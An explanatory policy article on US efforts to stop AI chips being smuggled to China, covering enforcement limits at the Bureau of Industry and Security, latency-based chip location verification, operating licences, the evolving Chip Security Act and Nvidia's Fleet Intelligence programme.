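Toner's argument looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Within a year of her testimony, DeepSeek had released models made with better chips than the ones she said it could no longer buy. That supports Jensen's case, but DeepSeek's progress alone can't show that controls are futile, because Chinese developers might have done better with free access to chips. Saif Khan, a former White House official, read the Blackwell report as a sign of how short of chips China was. Unemployment Labs offers some support for this view. The newest models it could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other Chinese developers still matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Those companies may have had other reasons not to switch, but scarcity is a plausible one.

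The controls therefore seem to restrict China's supply without reliably denying chips to any one company. DePue estimated that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, and possibly as few as 750 or as many as 6,000, for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek reported 2,048, so it is at least roughly right. These numbers are small compared with the think-tank estimate that smugglers moved at least 10,000 AI chips to China in 2024. If 10,000 Blackwells were smuggled into China in a year and better enforcement stopped three quarters of them, the remaining 2,500 would still be enough to train a V4-Pro. Such enforcement could greatly reduce how many of these models China trains and how widely it can run them, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined company from building one.

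## What the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot see, and Foster's remedy

Better enforcement would have to start with knowing where the chips are. Licensing happens before a sale, so if a reseller then passes the chips on, the paperwork shows only their intended destination. Foster's example is the emptied data centre in Singapore. He told AI researchers in 2025 that the first need is a way to detect such a disappearance, and the second is a way to disable the missing chips. He wants the hardware to help with both.

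### What BIS knows about chips abroad

Others have described BIS more harshly than Foster, who did not mention the bureau in that talk and complained more generally that "we at least have to know once smuggling has happened". Tim Fist, who co-wrote the think-tank estimate of smuggled chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting", meaning chips that had already gone overseas. He argued that even a rough location would let the bureau set aside the chips that were very probably in the right place. If 100,000 exported chips were due to report and 97,000 reported from the right country, investigators would have 3,000 left to investigate. Transformer called the bureau's resources "extremely constrained" and said that stopping smuggling had proved almost impossible.

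BIS is small for the job of enforcing export controls. In 2024 it had between 500 and 600 staff, and a single officer stationed abroad covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved more than ten times the 2026 budget. BIS makes more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, but these cover everything it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

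The Trump administration has been less worried. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the view that BIS has the tools and authorities it needs. He may be right about the authorities, because BIS can already attach conditions to a licence, as it did that month for the H200. It could probably require location checks without a new law. But BIS can make little use of its legal power to investigate chips if it doesn't know which ones to investigate.

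Kratsios's view is also somewhat at odds with the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which he signed and which recommended verifying the location of advanced chips. According to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, Foster said then that he was "encouraged" by the recommendation and that it closely matched his bill.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works roughly like this:

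1. Someone the government trusts puts a secure computer at a known place. Foster calls it a "trusted sentinel module".
2. The computer sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, which is a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the answer back.
4. The computer checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.
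5. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds through optical fibre, where signals cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the computer.

A chip could be much closer than the limit calculated from its response time, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs a moment to sign. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore over fibre. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and would conclude that a chip answering in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km.

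The position of the computer matters too. An answer within 10 milliseconds to a computer in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China, because no part of mainland China is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The same answer to a computer in Hanoi would prove very little, because a 1,000 km circle around Hanoi includes Shenzhen. Several computers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

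Foster's more precise version would put the trusted computer inside the data centre. If a chip responds in under 10 microseconds, a thousandth of the delay in the example above, it must be within about a mile of that computer. He thinks a locked-down iPhone could serve as the computer if someone connected it to the building's main network. The phone would get its own location from satellites, then check the chips one at a time. At 10 microseconds each, checking 100,000 chips would take one second.

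Others expect less precision than Foster. Fist spoke only of identifying the country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Foster's figure is one mile, probably because he would place a device on site, which somebody would have to install and protect. Twenty miles is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, though it might be hard to tell a chip in Hong Kong from one in Shenzhen.

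### What a location check misses

A roll call could have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no Nvidia chip to sign the challenge.

A missing response is harder to interpret. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, but honest owners also have chips that are broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. BIS would still need inspectors to follow up on missing responses. The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If somebody copied the key, a device in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

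The location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what they are using it for. It therefore can't catch remote rental, or distinguish a chip being used to design weapons from one running a chatbot. Foster told the researchers that proving location "doesn't actually stop you from stealing the chips".

### Operating licences

His second measure is meant to deal with theft. A chip would check for a valid operating licence each time it started up, and would not run without one. The owner might renew the licence every six months. Between renewals, the chip could check the licence offline, using a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Foster says Nvidia's modules already contain such a clock.

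If thieves moved a data centre to China in March and its licences ran until June, they could use the chips for about three months. In Foster's account, licences are checked at start-up, so the thieves might get more time by never restarting the chips. That would be difficult in a large cluster, where faults force restarts.

The owner must also be unable to remove the check, so Foster would require "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with software its manufacturer has approved. He admits he hasn't fully settled this part. Nvidia's public manuals, he said, "sort of go both ways" on whether a debugging mode can bypass secure boot, and he would not allow such a mode on exported chips. The chips would also have to prevent owners from reinstalling older software with a known flaw.

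Licences would also give governments influence over chips that nobody has stolen, because governments could enforce the reporting Foster expects of operators when licences came up for renewal. Foster said that if Elon Musk decided to stop reporting, the authorities could reply, "let's talk about it next time your license is renewed."

Foster does not want the US president alone to decide who gets a licence, so he proposes splitting the cryptographic key that issues licences among several countries. With six countries, for example, any four could issue a licence together and any three could block one, so the United States could do neither by itself. He calls this his "long game" and hopes it would make international AI safety conferences matter, because they would set the conditions for running the chips. He may find it difficult to persuade his Republican partners, who praise the Chip Security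 Act for advancing President Trump's plan.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The act has never contained most of this. In early May 2025, Foster told Reuters that his planned bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. The bill as introduced required location verification, but only a study of how to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. Foster accurately described the latter provision to the researchers as "a study but not a mandate".

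The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026, as House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records. The vote was 42-0, according to Legis1. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from "industry feedback". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two texts. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee's version at length, and the main changes are easy to follow:

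| | Introduced in May 2025 | Approved in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A "chip security mechanism", which can be a location signal or a periodic on-site audit |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two more years |
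| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |

The first change matters most because it would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and require only one kind. The choices include inspections, company statements and "pings", the timed signals described above, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Commerce could therefore satisfy the act with more visits and paperwork, which Foster set out to improve on. CSET found in a September 2026 publication that pings were the most cost-effective option.

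Rehman objects mainly that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move equipment before the inspectors arrive, so Rehman wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. The staging alleged in the Super Micro case supports this concern.

The bill also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. In his 2025 talk, Foster had described a mandate for manufacturers and distributors to keep a database of their chips' locations. Without such a list, it would be hard to check for missing chips, because nobody would know which chips should respond.

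If the act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. Anything like an operating licence might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until the chip changed hands or moved.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 legislators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to it, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Senate version of Foster's bill had gone to the Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman,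 Tim Scott, signalled support for the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to go into the package. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days, but Congress had not yet passed it. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the softer alternative seems to have survived. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also deals with remote access. Agreement among leaders does not guarantee that the bills will pass. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from the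 defence bill.

### Whether the chipmakers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has said since 2025 that the technology is readily available and much of it is already inside Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed that year agreed. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres.

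In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could technically meet the bill's location requirements. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, their reaction whenever technical safeguards came up was "yeah, of course we can do this." But Foster also said, "They never put anything in writing," and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster had not asked the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

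This is one legislator's recollection of private conversations, and it helps his own bill, but it is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". If the quotation is fair, the private remark was less revealing than it sounded. The group also says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, and the group replies that nobody can validate it at that scale while the industry opposes deploying it.

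Fleet Intelligence, a program Nvidia announced in December 2025, is better evidence. It lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the location feature uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing, and does not use GPS. Customers could choose whether to install the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia had opposed a hardware tracker but had since written software to do the same thing.

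In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether the program could prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Nvidia was disputing the need for tracking and did not say whether the program could work.

On November 30, 18 days after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia changed its policy and will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. It said this would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date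 for the requirement, which covers only one kind of customer.

The announcement makes it very hard to maintain that location tracking is infeasible in general. A narrower version of the association's objection still has some force. A program that reports the location of chips for a willing customer may not withstand a smuggler with money and engineers, and nobody has publicly tested one against such an opponent on a large scale. But Fist's sorting method can work with an imperfect system as long as most legally held chips report their locations, leaving BIS fewer to look for.

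Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology also support the act and say it would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The companies may hope to win business from it. The bill contains a similar argument, that reliable tracking would let the United States relax some controls and send allies larger shipments more quickly.

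### Back doors and the bill planned for 2027

Foreign buyers may not see it that way. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways for outsiders to reach or control a chip) in the H20, citing American legislators' calls for tracking. Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) covered the accusation. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches" and argued that adding them would give hackers a target.

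China had an interest in steering its companies towards Chinese chips, and a location check that the manufacturer discloses is not a back door in the usual sense. The back-door complaint is stronger against operating licences. Under Foster's plan, foreign governments could disable a data centre's chips by letting their licences expire, which an owner in Malaysia or the Gulf might dislike as much as one in China. Sharing the key among several countries would reduce the risk that one government misuses it, but the owner would still depend on somebody else's permission. An attacker could also issue licences to smugglers by stealing enough pieces of the key, or shut down honest users by blocking renewals.

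Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check that the licence is valid before a chip can connect. A chip that cannot connect would be of little use for training a large model, which takes many chips working together. He also expected "a lot of political pressure" on companies to verify locations properly after the Nvidia scandal. Reuters reported in 2025 that licensing would be technically more complex than location checks, and a customer-installed program such as Fleet Intelligence would not be enough for it, because a smuggler could choose not to install the program.
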